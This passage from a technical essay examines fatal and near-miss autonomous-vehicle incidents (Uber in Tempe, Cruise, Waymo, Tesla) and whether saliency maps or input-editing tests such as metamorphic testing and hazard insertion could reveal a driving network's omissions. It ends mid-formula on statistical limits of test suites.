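On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo testing an experimental driving system from Uber's Advanced Technologies Group killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. An Uber employee sat in the driver's seat to supervise the system. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent accident investigator, used the car's records to reconstruct the last seconds before the crash. The table condenses the timeline in the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

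| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Class given to the woman | Predicted path | Car's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | None | None |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other | Stationary | None |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Stationary | None |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and the left lane | None |
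| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | None |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the left lane | None |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's way | Plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Detects an emergency and holds back braking |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Sounds an alert and plans to slow gradually |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | – | – | Operator takes the wheel |

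Radar detected the woman when the car was about 350 feet (107 metres) away, followed by lidar, which measures distances with laser light. She becomes visible in the forward camera's recording only about 2 seconds before impact, so a saliency map of an earlier camera image would have had little trace of her to highlight.

The software predicted each object's path from its previous positions and from a goal that depended on its class. It normally gave a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane the goal of travelling along that lane. It gave an object classed as "other" no goal and treated it as stationary. Whenever an object's class changed, the software stopped using its previous positions.

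Losing those positions matters because a single sighting doesn't show which way someone is walking. Suppose a woman is 4 metres to the left of the car's path and walking towards it at 1.4 metres per second. From two sightings, the software could calculate her speed and predict that she will reach the path in 2.9 seconds. From the latest sighting alone, it would predict that she stays 4 metres away. In Tempe, the class assigned to the pedestrian changed so often that the software kept having to start again. When the class briefly stayed the same, it was wrong, and the software predicted that she would travel along the left lane like a car or a cyclist.

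Even if the software had classified the pedestrian correctly, it might not have predicted the crossing. It assigned no goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk, although it could predict that they would cross if it classified them continuously as pedestrians and measured their speed. The NTSB found that the design made no allowance for jaywalking. Uber trained its operators to watch for jaywalkers, and its test cars had driven this route about 50,000 times. The company had therefore recognized in its training course that jaywalkers were relevant but hadn't built this into the software.

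The investigation doesn't establish why the class kept changing. One passage in the NTSB's report attributes both the wrong class and the wrong path to the lack of a crosswalk. The report's later analysis connects the lack of a crosswalk only to the choice of goal, and describes identifying objects as difficult for any such system.

The last failure came from an operating rule. The system counted a situation as an emergency if avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 m/s² or changing the deceleration faster than 5 m/s³. In an emergency, it held back braking for one second while it checked for a false alarm or waited for the operator to take over. It did not alert the operator when this second began. If braking within those limits still could not prevent a collision after the delay, the system sounded an alert and slowed the car gradually, without using its full braking to soften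 the impact.

The logged speeds allow a rough estimate of how much each failure mattered. When lidar first classed the woman as a bicycle, 2.6 seconds before impact, the car was about 50 metres from her and could have stopped in about 42 metres without exceeding either limit, so a correct prediction then could have prevented the crash. At 1.2 seconds, the car was about 22 metres away, and braking immediately within the limits would have reduced the impact speed only from 39 mph to about 35 mph. With the limit of 20 m/s³ that Uber adopted after the crash, the impact speed would have been about 23 mph. The one-second delay therefore did less harm than the earlier wrong predictions, and the limit on how quickly braking could build up also mattered.

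The NTSB found that the probable cause of the crash was the operator looking at her phone instead of watching the road. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and oversight among the contributing factors. Uber had also arranged for Volvo's emergency braking to switch off whenever the experimental system was driving.

We can only infer whether a saliency map would have revealed the omission. A map of the "vehicle" or "bicycle" score would probably have marked the woman, since the software was responding to something where she stood, and this might have reassured an engineer. But a map of the planned speed, computed over the tracked objects, might have assigned her zero importance until 1.5 seconds before impact, because the planner disregarded stationary "other" objects outside the car's path and assumed vehicles and bicycles would stay in their lane. Both maps would be correct, since they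 explain different outputs.

According to the logs, the car slowed from 44.8 to 43.2 mph for a right turn at the next junction before the system detected an emergency. An observer could have mistaken this for a response to the woman.

### San Francisco: a person the car no longer detected

On 2 October 2023, a car driven by a person hit a woman in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise driverless taxi. The taxi hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her underneath and dragged her 20 feet (6 metres), as Fortune (2024) reported. She survived with severe injuries.

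Cruise hired the engineering firm Exponent to find the technical cause of the accident. According to IoT M2M Council's *Accident report slams Cruise leadership*, Exponent found that the taxi had correctly detected, classified and tracked the woman before the first collision. After hitting her, it misclassified the collision as a side impact, so it pulled over when it should have made an emergency stop.

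By then, the woman was out of view of the taxi's lidar object detection, according to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*. The taxi also incorrectly estimated its own position and misidentified which part of it had hit her, according to CarSifu's *How GM's Cruise robotaxi tech failures led it to drag pedestrian*.

These press accounts should be read with some caution. Dan Luu read five news stories about the Quinn Emanuel report, then skimmed the report itself, and thought that four of the stories were probably by writers who hadn't read it. The safety researcher Philip Koopman (2024) also notes in a study of the crash that Cruise published a redacted version of the technical analysis.

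However, Cruise's recall notice supports the central finding. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, quoted the notice when it closed its investigation. According to the notice, the collision detection software could make a car pull over when it should stay still. This could happen after a collision with "a pedestrian positioned low on the ground". The recall covered software versions on 950 vehicles.

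A saliency map of the object detector's output after the impact probably wouldn't have helped, because the detector could no longer locate the woman from the lidar data. The public accounts don't establish whether the collision classifier was a neural network, so it's also unclear whether a saliency map could explain its "side impact" decision.

It is more useful to ask whether the taxi's earlier tracking of the woman affected its decision to move. The taxi had tracked her directly ahead, then registered a collision and lost track of her. A human driver would suspect that she was under the car. An engineer could replay the recording with the woman removed from the earlier frames and see whether the taxi still pulled over. If nothing changed, the decision did not use information that the system had moments before.

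### School buses: cars that stopped and then drove on

In the United States, drivers generally have to stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights or has extended its stop arm, a sign that swings out from the side. In September 2025, a driverless Waymo car in Atlanta stopped for such a bus, then drove around the front of it and past the stop arm while children were getting off. NHTSA opened an investigation into the company's cars the following month (*Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025).

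Waymo recalled the software on 3,067 vehicles that December. According to Waymo's explanation in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the cars did respond to the buses at first. But the software also includes features that keep a car from blocking priority vehicles, such as buses, and an update had changed how it predicted other road users' intentions. As a result, the software could determine that a car waiting for a school bus was in the bus's way and make the car drive on to make room.

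In the affected cases, the car had reacted to the bus, but a second consideration overrode the first. A saliency map could easily obscure this because both considerations involve the same bus. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a score for staying still rises by 0.8 because of the stop arm and falls by 0.9 because the car appears to be blocking the bus. If the map combines both effects into one number for the whole bus, that number is −0.1, and the bus looks almost irrelevant even though it caused two strong responses. Waymo's report doesn't describe how the software weighs these considerations or whether a neural network does the weighing.

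An engineer could separate the two effects by editing the scene. Retracting the stop arm while leaving the bus in place would show whether the signal still mattered. Changing the bus's predicted movement would show whether that prediction mattered.

Waymo updated all the affected cars between 5 and 17 November 2025 so that avoiding an obstruction would no longer take priority over staying stopped for a school bus. It linked 12 traffic citations to the fault and reported no collisions. But *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (Topka, 2025), an email from NHTSA to Waymo, refers to a letter from Austin's school district that lists 19 incidents in that city alone.

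On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to examine whether the company's remedy was adequate. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reported that most of the incidents occurred after Waymo had finished the update. NHTSA has not yet determined what caused them.

Most of the Waymo school bus incidents NHTSA counted came after the software update, which shows that the update didn't end the incidents, but not that it had no effect. The faulty software was in wide use for only about two months, while NHTSA may have counted later incidents over a longer period. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) reports that the total isn't public and that Waymo says it has had no citations since March. The lack of citations is mildly encouraging, but a car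 can pass a bus illegally without getting a citation, and schools close for the summer.

At least one of the later incidents had a different immediate cause. According to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus on 12 January 2026 and sent a remote assistant a query about whether the bus had active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five vehicles with human drivers also passed the bus. The account is preliminary, and the NTSB hasn't determined the probable cause.

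The car's software had detected that the scene might require it to stay still, and it sent the right question to a remote assistant. A saliency map of its perception network might have highlighted the bus and the stop arms, but it couldn't have shown that the assistant would answer wrongly. An audit of this system would have to include the remote assistants, for example by showing them recorded school-bus scenes and counting their mistakes.

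### Closed construction zones

In June 2026, Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 vehicles after some of them drove past ramp closures into construction sites. Daniel Miller reported the recall for a Los Angeles television station in *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones* (2026).

The behaviour alone doesn't show which stage failed. The perception software could have missed the cones or signs, or detected them without recognising that they closed the ramp. The planner could also have received information about the closure but given more weight to its intended route. A saliency map would be most useful in the first two cases, provided the system used a neural network to detect the cones or recognise the closure. In the third, a map of the perception output could correctly mark every cone and make the car look safer than it was.

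To tell these cases apart, an investigator would need the list of detected objects, the car's internal record of which roads were open, and the routes it evaluated. The investigator could then remove the cones from a recording, rerun the software, and see which of these changed.

### Tesla: when the camera image is degraded

NHTSA is investigating Tesla over cases in which glare, fog or dust may have removed relevant information before the driving software could use it. The software, sold as Full Self-Driving, relies on cameras and requires driver supervision. One of the crashes killed Johna Story, 71, on an Arizona highway in November 2023. She had got out of her car to help direct traffic after earlier accidents in sun glare. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *特斯拉就首例FSD行人致命事故达成和解，NHTSA调查持续深入* (2026) that her family and Tesla had settled a lawsuit over her death.

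NHTSA began a preliminary evaluation in October 2024 and upgraded it in March 2026 to an engineering analysis, the stage before the agency closes a case or seeks a recall. The analysis covers about 3.2 million vehicles and nine crashes, one of which caused a death and another an injury. *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026), from the Chinese outlet 快科技, reports that NHTSA sent Tesla 24 requests for information in July 2026, with answers due by 12 August. One request concerns an internal Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us". The inquiry appeared to be still open in early December 2026.

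According to IT之家, NHTSA found that Tesla's system failed to detect common road conditions that impair a camera's view and didn't give drivers enough time to react. Tesla responded that it had updated its camera hardware and improved its software. The outlet's account doesn't establish what happened inside Tesla's neural networks.

Glare can erase a person from an image. Suppose pixel brightness runs from 0 to 1, with a pedestrian's coat at 0.3 and the road behind it at 0.5. If glare adds 0.7 to both, they would be at 1.0 and 1.2, but the camera can't record anything above 1, so it records both as 1. The pedestrian is then effectively missing from the network's input.

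The glare itself is still in the image, however, and it should make the car slow down or warn the driver that it can't see the road ahead. If the system has a score for poor visibility, a saliency map could show whether that score depends on the washed-out area. Ignoring the glare is one of the few omissions in these cases that a map might reveal directly. Adding artificial glare to clear images and checking whether the score rises would be a stronger test.

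The driver also has to notice the warning. 快科技 reported that NHTSA is examining a 2024 change in which Tesla changed its degraded-performance alert from red to yellow and removed the sound. A saliency map of the visibility score could look perfect even if the driver missed the alert.

A person can also be missing from a clear image. In January 2026, a Waymo car struck a child who ran out from behind a double-parked SUV near a school in California, causing minor injuries, according to NHTSA. It was drop-off time, and other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles were nearby. A careful driver would slow down for these cues even while the SUV hid the child. An engineer could use a saliency map or removal test to check whether the car's chosen speed depended on them.

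### Comparing the cases

The last column of the table is analysis. It doesn't come from the investigations.

| Incident | Stage at which the failure occurred | Could a saliency map have shown it? |
|---|---|---|
| Uber, Tempe | Classification, tracking, prediction and braking rules | Possibly, if it covered the planner's response to each tracked object |
| Cruise, San Francisco | Detection after impact and classification of the collision | Unlikely from the data after impact |
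| Waymo recall, school buses | Prediction, which led the planner to the wrong priority | Unlikely, because both responses involved the bus |
| Waymo, Austin, January 2026 | A remote assistant's wrong answer | No |
| Waymo, construction zones | Unclear from the behaviour | Only if a network failed to detect or interpret the closure |
| Tesla, reduced visibility | Sensing and detection of poor visibility | Possibly for the response to glare, but not for a person the glare had erased |

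None of these records clearly documents the simplest kind of omission, in which a pedestrian is plainly visible in a camera image and a neural network doesn't respond. That isn't good evidence that such omissions are rare, because investigators can most easily identify failures that leave a trace, such as a changed classification or a message to a remote assistant. If a network fails to respond to someone, there may be no log entry about that person.

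The cases also show why it matters which output an engineer examines. In Tempe, the perception software responded to the woman long before the planner did. In Austin, the car's decision to stop and its decision to drive on came from different parts of the system. A saliency map that explains only the earlier response in either incident could falsely reassure an engineer about the later one.

### What logs and reconstructions added

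The Tempe investigators could identify several failures because the car had recorded its intermediate results, including each class it assigned and path it predicted. Uber also provided a playback of the sensor data at the NTSB's request. Most of the data from Volvo's own recorders duplicated Uber's records of the car's motion, and investigators confirmed that the two sources agreed. Volvo's data couldn't confirm the classes or predicted paths, so the investigators depended on Uber's data for those.

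Uber then ran the sensor data from the crash through a newer version of its software. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, the new version classified the woman as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact, predicted that she would cross, and began braking more than 4 seconds before impact. If the result is right, the sensors had recorded enough information to recognise her, which a saliency map of the old software could not have shown. But Uber ran the test itself, and because it had changed many parts of the software, the result doesn't show which change made the difference.

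Volvo simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement to test the emergency braking that had been off during the crash. The simulated car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed the sensors worked perfectly, which probably made the results too favourable. Physical tests by Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-safety organisation, gave these results some support. According to the NTSB, a standard Volvo of the same model either avoided a dummy pushing a bicycle or slowed down a lot before hitting it.

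Records from outside the car can reveal omissions that the car's own software would never flag. In the January incident in Austin, the bus had cameras that photograph vehicles passing its stop arms, whether or not the vehicle registers a violation. IT之家 reported that NHTSA found limits in Tesla's data and labelling may have led to underreporting of crashes. An audit that starts from the company's own list of failures would miss any crash left off that list.

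Even a detailed record helps only if the company shares it. California's motor vehicle department suspended Cruise's driverless permits partly because, it said, Cruise hadn't disclosed at a meeting the morning after the crash that its taxi had dragged the woman.

Saliency maps don't appear in the NTSB's technical report on Tempe, its preliminary account of the Austin incident, Waymo's recall report on school buses or NHTSA's document opening that investigation. Engineers may still have used them privately, and unpublished material from the other investigations could include some.

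Saliency maps could help explain why the software kept changing its classification of the woman, a question the Tempe investigation left open. An engineer with the original software and sensor data could map the "pedestrian" score for each lidar frame and look for parts of the scene that lowered it. If the bicycle had a large negative value on the map, the engineer could delete its lidar points and check whether the software then recognised the woman as a pedestrian.

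## Changing the input to find what the model does not respond to

An engineer who suspects that a braking network ignores pedestrians can test this without a saliency map. The engineer puts a pedestrian in the car's path, keeps everything else the same, and checks whether the braking score rises. Bilodeau and colleagues' theorems are one reason to test a model directly like this instead of relying on an attribution method. The engineer still has to know which feature should matter and how much the output should change.

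### A pedestrian at three distances and in three kinds of light

Suppose the car is travelling at 10 metres per second (36 km/h) and brakes when the score passes 0.5. The engineer runs the network on nine pairs of scenes. Each cell of the table gives two invented scores, the first without the pedestrian and the second with.

| Distance | Daylight | Dusk | Unlit road at night |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 0.06 → 0.91 | 0.07 → 0.74 | 0.12 → 0.13 |
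| 20 m | 0.05 → 0.82 | 0.07 → 0.46 | 0.11 → 0.11 |
| 40 m | 0.05 → 0.31 | 0.06 → 0.09 | 0.11 → 0.11 |

To stop within $d$ metres from speed $v$, a car must decelerate at $v^2/2d$, which is 5 m/s² at 10 metres, 2.5 at 20 and 1.25 at 40. The engineer decides that the car must brake at 10 and 20 metres. At 40 metres the score should rise, but it doesn't have to pass 0.5 yet.

The network meets this standard in daylight. At dusk it fails at 20 metres, where the score reaches only 0.46, but it does respond to the pedestrian, and a slightly lower threshold would make the car brake. On the unlit road, the scores with and without the pedestrian are almost the same at every distance, so this is an omission that no threshold would fix.

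The rise of 0.03 at dusk and 40 metres is harder to interpret. The engineer could compare it with the effect of edits that shouldn't matter, such as adding a dustbin to the pavement. If those often move the score by 0.03, the rise is no evidence that the network detected the person. When a model's output is partly random, the runs with and without the edit should use the same random seed.

The engineer also needs scenes in which a pedestrian stands well away from the road, because a network that brakes for every person in view could pass all nine tests above and still be useless in a city.

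### Metamorphic testing

In these scenes the engineer knows roughly what the car should do, but often nobody knows the correct output, such as the exact steering angle for a bend or the full list of objects in a lidar scan. Software testers call this the oracle problem. Metamorphic testing avoids it by applying a change $T$ to the input $x$ and checking whether the program's two outputs, $f(x)$ and $f(T(x))$, are related as they should be. For example, adding a red light ahead should never make a car speed up. If it does, at least one of the two outputs is wrong, even if the tester can't tell which.

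The choice of relation determines whether the test can find an omission. A network that always outputs a braking score of 0.08 passes if the relation says that adding a pedestrian must not lower the score, and fails only if the relation requires the score to rise. Many metamorphic tests require the output to stay the same, for instance when the weather changes, and a network that ignores its input entirely would pass all of them.

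Zhi Quan Zhou and Liqun Sun (2019) used a relation that can reveal missed objects. They tested the part of Apollo, Baidu's driving software, that finds obstacles in lidar data. Apollo ignores lidar points outside the drivable area, so adding a few points there shouldn't stop it from detecting an obstacle on the road. They added random points outside the drivable area to 1,000 recorded frames and counted the detected obstacles before and after.

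| Random points added | Frames in which the software found fewer obstacles |
|---|---|
| 10 | 2.7% |
| 100 | 12.1% |
| 1,000 | 33.5% |

A frame normally contained more than 100,000 points, so even the largest addition was about 1% of the data. In one frame, ten extra points made a pedestrian disappear from the output.

The test is lenient because it compares only the number of obstacles. If a pedestrian disappeared and a false obstacle appeared elsewhere, the frame would pass. But some of the obstacles that disappeared may have been false detections. Zhou and Sun also didn't test Apollo's tracking software, which might have kept track of an obstacle that was missed in one frame. They reported the fault to Baidu eight days before the Tempe crash, and Baidu confirmed it. The result has no direct bearing on that crash, because Uber's car ran different software.

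Writing the relations by hand takes time, so *AutoMT* (Liang, Tan and colleagues, 2025) used language models to derive them from 110 German and Californian traffic rules. Each relation has a setting, a change and an expected response. For example, if the car is approaching an intersection and the tester adds a red light, the car should slow down. Image software then made the changes in recorded footage. Six models that predict speed and steering violated the relations in about 9% to 28% of cases.

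Many of the generated tests were faulty. Only 41% of the German test scenes and 48% of the Californian ones passed the automatic validity checks. Most of the others failed because the image software hadn't made the requested change. Some relations also hold only in certain situations. For example, a new 50 km/h sign is no reason to slow down if the car is already doing 30 km/h. When 15 licensed drivers reviewed 118 of the valid pairs, they agreed with the test result 66.2% of the time. The published breakdown implies that the tests caught about 61% of the cases the drivers considered wrong.

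### Hazards inserted into real driving scenes

Several studies from late 2026 run paired tests on models that plan a car's path. *ReactBench-AD* (Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues, 2026) inserts a crossing pedestrian, a standing pedestrian or a stationary car into recorded scenes. It places each one where the recorded car's front bumper would be 0.5 to 2 seconds later, so a car that kept driving as recorded would hit it.

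A plan can miss the object by luck, so they scored two plans against it. The model made one plan, $y^E$, from the edited scene and the other, $y^O$, from the original scene, without seeing the object. If $P$ is the percentage of plans that avoid causing a collision and stay on the drivable road, and $S^E$ is the edited scene, the benefit of seeing the object is

$$\Delta P = P(y^E; S^E) - P(y^O; S^E)$$

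The table shows this benefit in percentage points for objects 2 seconds ahead, in 3,228 scenes from the driving benchmark NAVSIM.

| Model | Crossing pedestrian | Standing pedestrian | Stationary car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 8.7 | 17.6 | 28.8 |
| Alpamayo 2 | 8.4 | 12.3 | 22.4 |
| AutoVLA | 0.9 | 1.0 | 3.3 |
| ReCogDrive | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1.9 |
| DriveWAM | 0.1 | 2.1 | 5.6 |
| SimWAM | 0.2 | 0.7 | 2.3 |

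The two Alpamayo models were at a disadvantage because these scenes didn't match the camera set-up they were trained on. In scenes that matched, Alpamayo 1.5 gained 35.7 points for a standing pedestrian, the best result in the study, but 62% of its plans were still unsafe. Emergency braking could have prevented every collision with the inserted objects except some where the object was half a second ahead, so lack of time doesn't explain the unsafe plans.

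When a crossing pedestrian was inserted, 34.9% of AutoVLA's plans differed from the original by less than 5 centimetres on average. The Alpamayo models' written reasoning mentioned most inserted pedestrians and called for slowing or stopping, but the planned path usually didn't slow enough. Testing only the written reasoning would have found no omission in those cases.

Cercola, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Perceives but Doesn't Brake*, looked for the cause in Alpamayo 1.5. They used simulated scenes that were identical except for a stationary obstacle 8 to 30 metres ahead. The model's plans ran into the obstacle 58.1% of the time, yet a simple probe of its visual representation could still tell the scenes with an obstacle from the empty ones almost perfectly. When the obstacle was 8 metres ahead, most plans braked nearly to a stop, but too late.

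The length of the planned path depended mainly on the car's past speed. In a set of unusual real scenes, such as roadworks, removing the record of the car's past motion changed the planned distance about 12 times as much as blanking the cameras did. This resembles the causal confusion that de Haan and colleagues described.

A single planned path could make a model look worse than it is, because a real car replans as it gets closer. So Cercola and colleagues also let the model drive in 24 reconstructed scenes, with and without a stopped vehicle in its lane. Adding the vehicle raised the share of drives with a frontal collision by 54 percentage points. In recorded real driving, only 2.5% of the model's plans ran into a stationary object. Human drivers rarely have to brake hard for one, so recordings of their driving contain few tests for this omission.

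A model's score on a standard benchmark can rise even as the model benefits less from seeing a relevant object. Theodoridis and colleagues compared three training stages of ReCogDrive at speeds below 20 km/h. From the first stage to the last, its score on the usual benchmark rose from 84.1 to 90.8, while the benefit of seeing a stationary car fell from 10.4 points to 3.3.

The same kind of edited scene can also help repair the model. Theodoridis and colleagues briefly trained an earlier version of ReCogDrive to brake for inserted objects. Its average benefit rose from 0.5 points to 41.4, while its usual benchmark score fell by only 0.2. Half of the edited training scenes had the object off the car's path, so that the model wouldn't learn to brake at any sign of editing. The retrained model also braked more for animals, which were not included in this training.

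### A change in the output may be the wrong change

A network may respond to a pedestrian by swerving towards them, and a test that measures only the size of the change would count this as a success. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Leaderboard*, deleted pedestrians from real images and compared six models' plans with and without them. They counted a response as avoidance only if seeing the pedestrian moved the plan by at least half a metre and added at least half a metre of clearance. In 787 cases, the plan made without the pedestrian would have come within a metre of them. Only 15 of the responses in these cases (1.9%) counted as avoidance.

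The plan moved noticeably in 121 cases. It moved away from the pedestrian in 43 of them and closer in 42, and the clearance changed little in the rest.

Yang and colleagues also darkened the images to imitate night, which moved the plans of all six models further than deleting a pedestrian did. Three of the models planned to go faster in the dark, one of them by 37%. A careful driver might slow down at night, so some change could be reasonable, but speeding up is hard to defend.

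In *ExceptionDrive*, Luo, Sun and colleagues (2026) inserted hazards such as collapsed road surfaces and pedestrians emerging from behind other objects. Seven planners shifted their paths by 1.3 to 2.2 metres on average, yet their plans entered the hazardous area in 78% to 92% of cases. The main results don't include how often the original plans would have crossed the same area, so it isn't clear how much the shifts helped.

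### When covering an object changes the output

The easiest way to remove a pedestrian from an image is to paint a black rectangle over them. But the network's training data probably didn't include streets with black rectangles, so it may react to the rectangle itself. *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, the source of the earlier example of a flatworm misclassified as a crossword puzzle, calls such errors "missingness bias."

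This bias can hide an omission. Suppose the braking score is 0.08 with the pedestrian in view, and covering the pedestrian with a black rectangle raises it to 0.35 because the network mistakes the rectangle for the back of a van. The engineer concludes from the change that the network was using the pedestrian, although it ignored them. The bias can also make a real response look like an omission. If the network responds to both the pedestrian and the rectangle with a score of 0.4, covering the pedestrian doesn't change the score.

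*Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* compares a convolutional network, ResNet-50, with a small vision transformer. The researchers blacked out 16-by-16-pixel patches in the ResNet's input and removed the same patches entirely from the transformer's input. A convolutional network can't leave patches out because it slides its filters over a complete grid.

When the researchers blacked out half of each photograph at random, the ResNet's predictions shifted towards a few unrelated classes, such as mazes, crossword puzzles and cartons. Its predictions changed quickly even when the researchers removed the least important patches first. Once a quarter of the image was gone, most of its new predictions had little to do with the picture. The transformer's good result on the flatworm photograph was typical.

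The bias also undermines the removal tests that researchers use to check saliency maps. On the ResNet, removing the regions LIME marked changed the answer about as often as removing random regions. On the transformer, removing LIME's regions had a clearly larger effect than removing random ones.

Replacing black with other fillings doesn't solve the problem. Using the average colour or random colours gave much the same result. Blurring reduced the bias, but people could still roughly recognise the blurred objects, so blurring a pedestrian may not remove them from the image. Training the ResNet with half of the patches blacked out made it much less sensitive to them, but the retrained network is a different model from the one in the car.

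Dropping patches is the best of these options for a transformer, but it can remove more than the intended region, because the researchers dropped every patch that overlapped it. A pedestrian who is 40 pixels wide and 100 tall fills 4,000 pixels but can overlap 32 patches, which cover 8,192 pixels. Dropping patches also leaves a gap in the input rather than an empty road, and a cautious network might reasonably brake because the input doesn't show what is there.

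Whatever fills the patch, the engineer can put the same patch on an empty stretch of road and measure how much the score changes. This roughly shows how much of the original change came from the patch itself.

### Errors in generated scenes

Image generators can replace the pedestrian with plausible road, or insert one where there was none. This avoids the black rectangle, but the test can go wrong in other ways. An inserted car has to face the right way for its lane and match the scene in size and lighting. *TrafficImag* (2026), which tests image generators, also requires it to touch the road and disappear behind nearer objects. In Liang and colleagues' study, the software removed trees while adding pedestrians, so the scenes with and without pedestrians also differed in their trees.

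Incomplete removal makes the network look less responsive than it is, because part of the person is still in the scene. Yang and colleagues ran a separate object detector on their edited images, and it still found the pedestrian in 8.5% of them. When they applied their removal software to empty road, the plans moved 5% to 17% as much as when it removed a person.

Insertion has a different weakness, because a model might fail to brake only because the pedestrian looks fake. Theodoridis and colleagues found that a standard detector recognised 99.3% of their inserted objects, but this doesn't show that the objects looked natural. For stronger evidence, they used 308 unedited images with a real, nearly stationary vehicle ahead. They changed only the speed that three of the models received as an input, so that the car appeared to be heading for a collision. With 1.5 seconds left, at most 1% of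 the plans were safe, although moderate braking would have been enough to avoid a collision.

Luo and colleagues had a language model that can read images review their edits, then inspected 168 approved edits by hand and found that five failed. This 3% error rate can't explain why planners entered the hazardous area in most scenes, but it would matter a great deal in an audit for an omission that occurs once in a hundred cases.

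### Searching for differences the model does not notice

All of these tests start with a feature someone has chosen. A search can instead hold the model's response fixed and see how much the input can change. If a change leaves the output the same, the model is invariant to it. Many invariances are useful, since the colour of a pedestrian's coat shouldn't affect a braking network's output. A model is excessively invariant when its output also stays the same as the input changes in a way that matters.

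In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019) used networks that can run backwards to reconstruct an image from their full output. Only part of this output determines the class. They combined that part from one image with the rest from another and ran the network backwards. The picture it produced looked like the second image, but the network gave it exactly the same class scores as the first. This worked for handwritten digits and for ImageNet photographs.

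"Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability" attributes the neglect of relevant features to the usual training objective, which rewards a network for getting the label right but not for using all of those features. In one experiment, each image of a digit had an added pixel whose position gave away the label. The networks learned to use the pixel and neglected the shape of the digit, so they did badly once the pixel was removed. A braking network trained on people at zebra crossings could similarly learn to use the crossing and neglect the people.

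Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, studied small changes to an input that alter the correct answer but not the model's. They call the altered inputs invariance-based adversarial examples, in contrast to ordinary adversarial examples, which change the model's answer but not the correct one. The researchers altered handwritten digits until people read them as different digits, while models trained to resist small changes kept their original answers. Some of these models had mathematical proofs of their robustness.

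Such a proof can guarantee that a network ignores something it should attend to. Suppose a network provably gives the same answer whenever no pixel changes by more than 0.05, on a scale from 0 to 1. If a distant pedestrian in dark clothes differs from the road behind them by at most 0.05 at every pixel, adding the pedestrian can't change the answer. The network must therefore be wrong either with the pedestrian or without.

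Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) took the search furthest in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*. In the study of colour vision, metamers are physically different lights that look the same to a person. A model metamer is an input that produces nearly the same activations as a natural image or sound in some layer $h$ of a network. To make one, the researchers started from noise, $x'$, and adjusted it to reduce the difference from the activations for the natural input $x$:

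$$\min_{x'} \lVert h(x') - h(x) \rVert^2$$

Metamers from the late layers of many vision and hearing models were unrecognisable to people, although the models responded to them as they did to the originals. Other models often failed to recognise them too, which suggests that many of the invariances were specific to one model rather than required by the task. Adversarial training made the metamers easier for people to recognise, but did not close the gap between people and models.

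A car's camera will never record a metamer that looks like noise, so such a metamer isn't direct evidence that a braking network would ignore a pedestrian. To find omissions, an engineer would have to restrict the search to realistic street scenes. The engineer could start from an empty road and search for scenes that differ from it as much as possible while the braking score stays at 0.08. A person would then have to check whether anything added to the scene should have made the car brake.

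### What a clean set of tests proves

If a network fails a proportion $p$ of all possible tests, the probability that it passes $n$ independent tests in a row is $(1-p)^n$. The largest failure rate that is still plausible at the 95% level is the one that makes this probability 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, rounded. After 300 tests without a failure, the network could still fail up to about 1% of the time. The engineer would need 300,000 tests without a failure to bring the limit down to one failure in 100,000. A single failure in 300 tests raises the limit to about 1.6%.

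Theodoridis and colleagues used this calculation to check their own edits. They inspected 100 images for objects that wrongly appeared in front of or behind something else. They found none and concluded that fewer than 3% of such images contained this error.

The tests have to be independent, and frames from the same drive aren't. Suppose the 300 tests come from 10 streets and the result is always the same within a street. The engineer then has only 10 independent tests, and the limit is 26%. Cercola and colleagues allowed for this by treating each site as a unit when they calculated their margins of error.

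The limit also assumes that the test detects every failure. Drivers judged that Liang and colleagues' tests detected only 61% of failures. With that detection rate, 300 tests that find no failures are still consistent with a failure rate of up to about 1.6%.

A test is informative only if the scene requires the model to respond. Yang and colleagues estimated that 14 images were enough to show that darkening the image affected each model more than removing a pedestrian did. They would have needed between 57 and 1,326 images for most of the models to tell whether seeing the pedestrian made a plan safer, because few of the scenes called for a reaction.

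### Features that matter in combination

A network can respond to a feature in one setting and ignore it in another. Let $p$ be 1 if a pedestrian is in the road, $n$ be 1 at night and $w$ be 1 if the road is wet, and suppose the braking score is

$$S = 0.08 + 0.8\,p\,(1 - nw)$$

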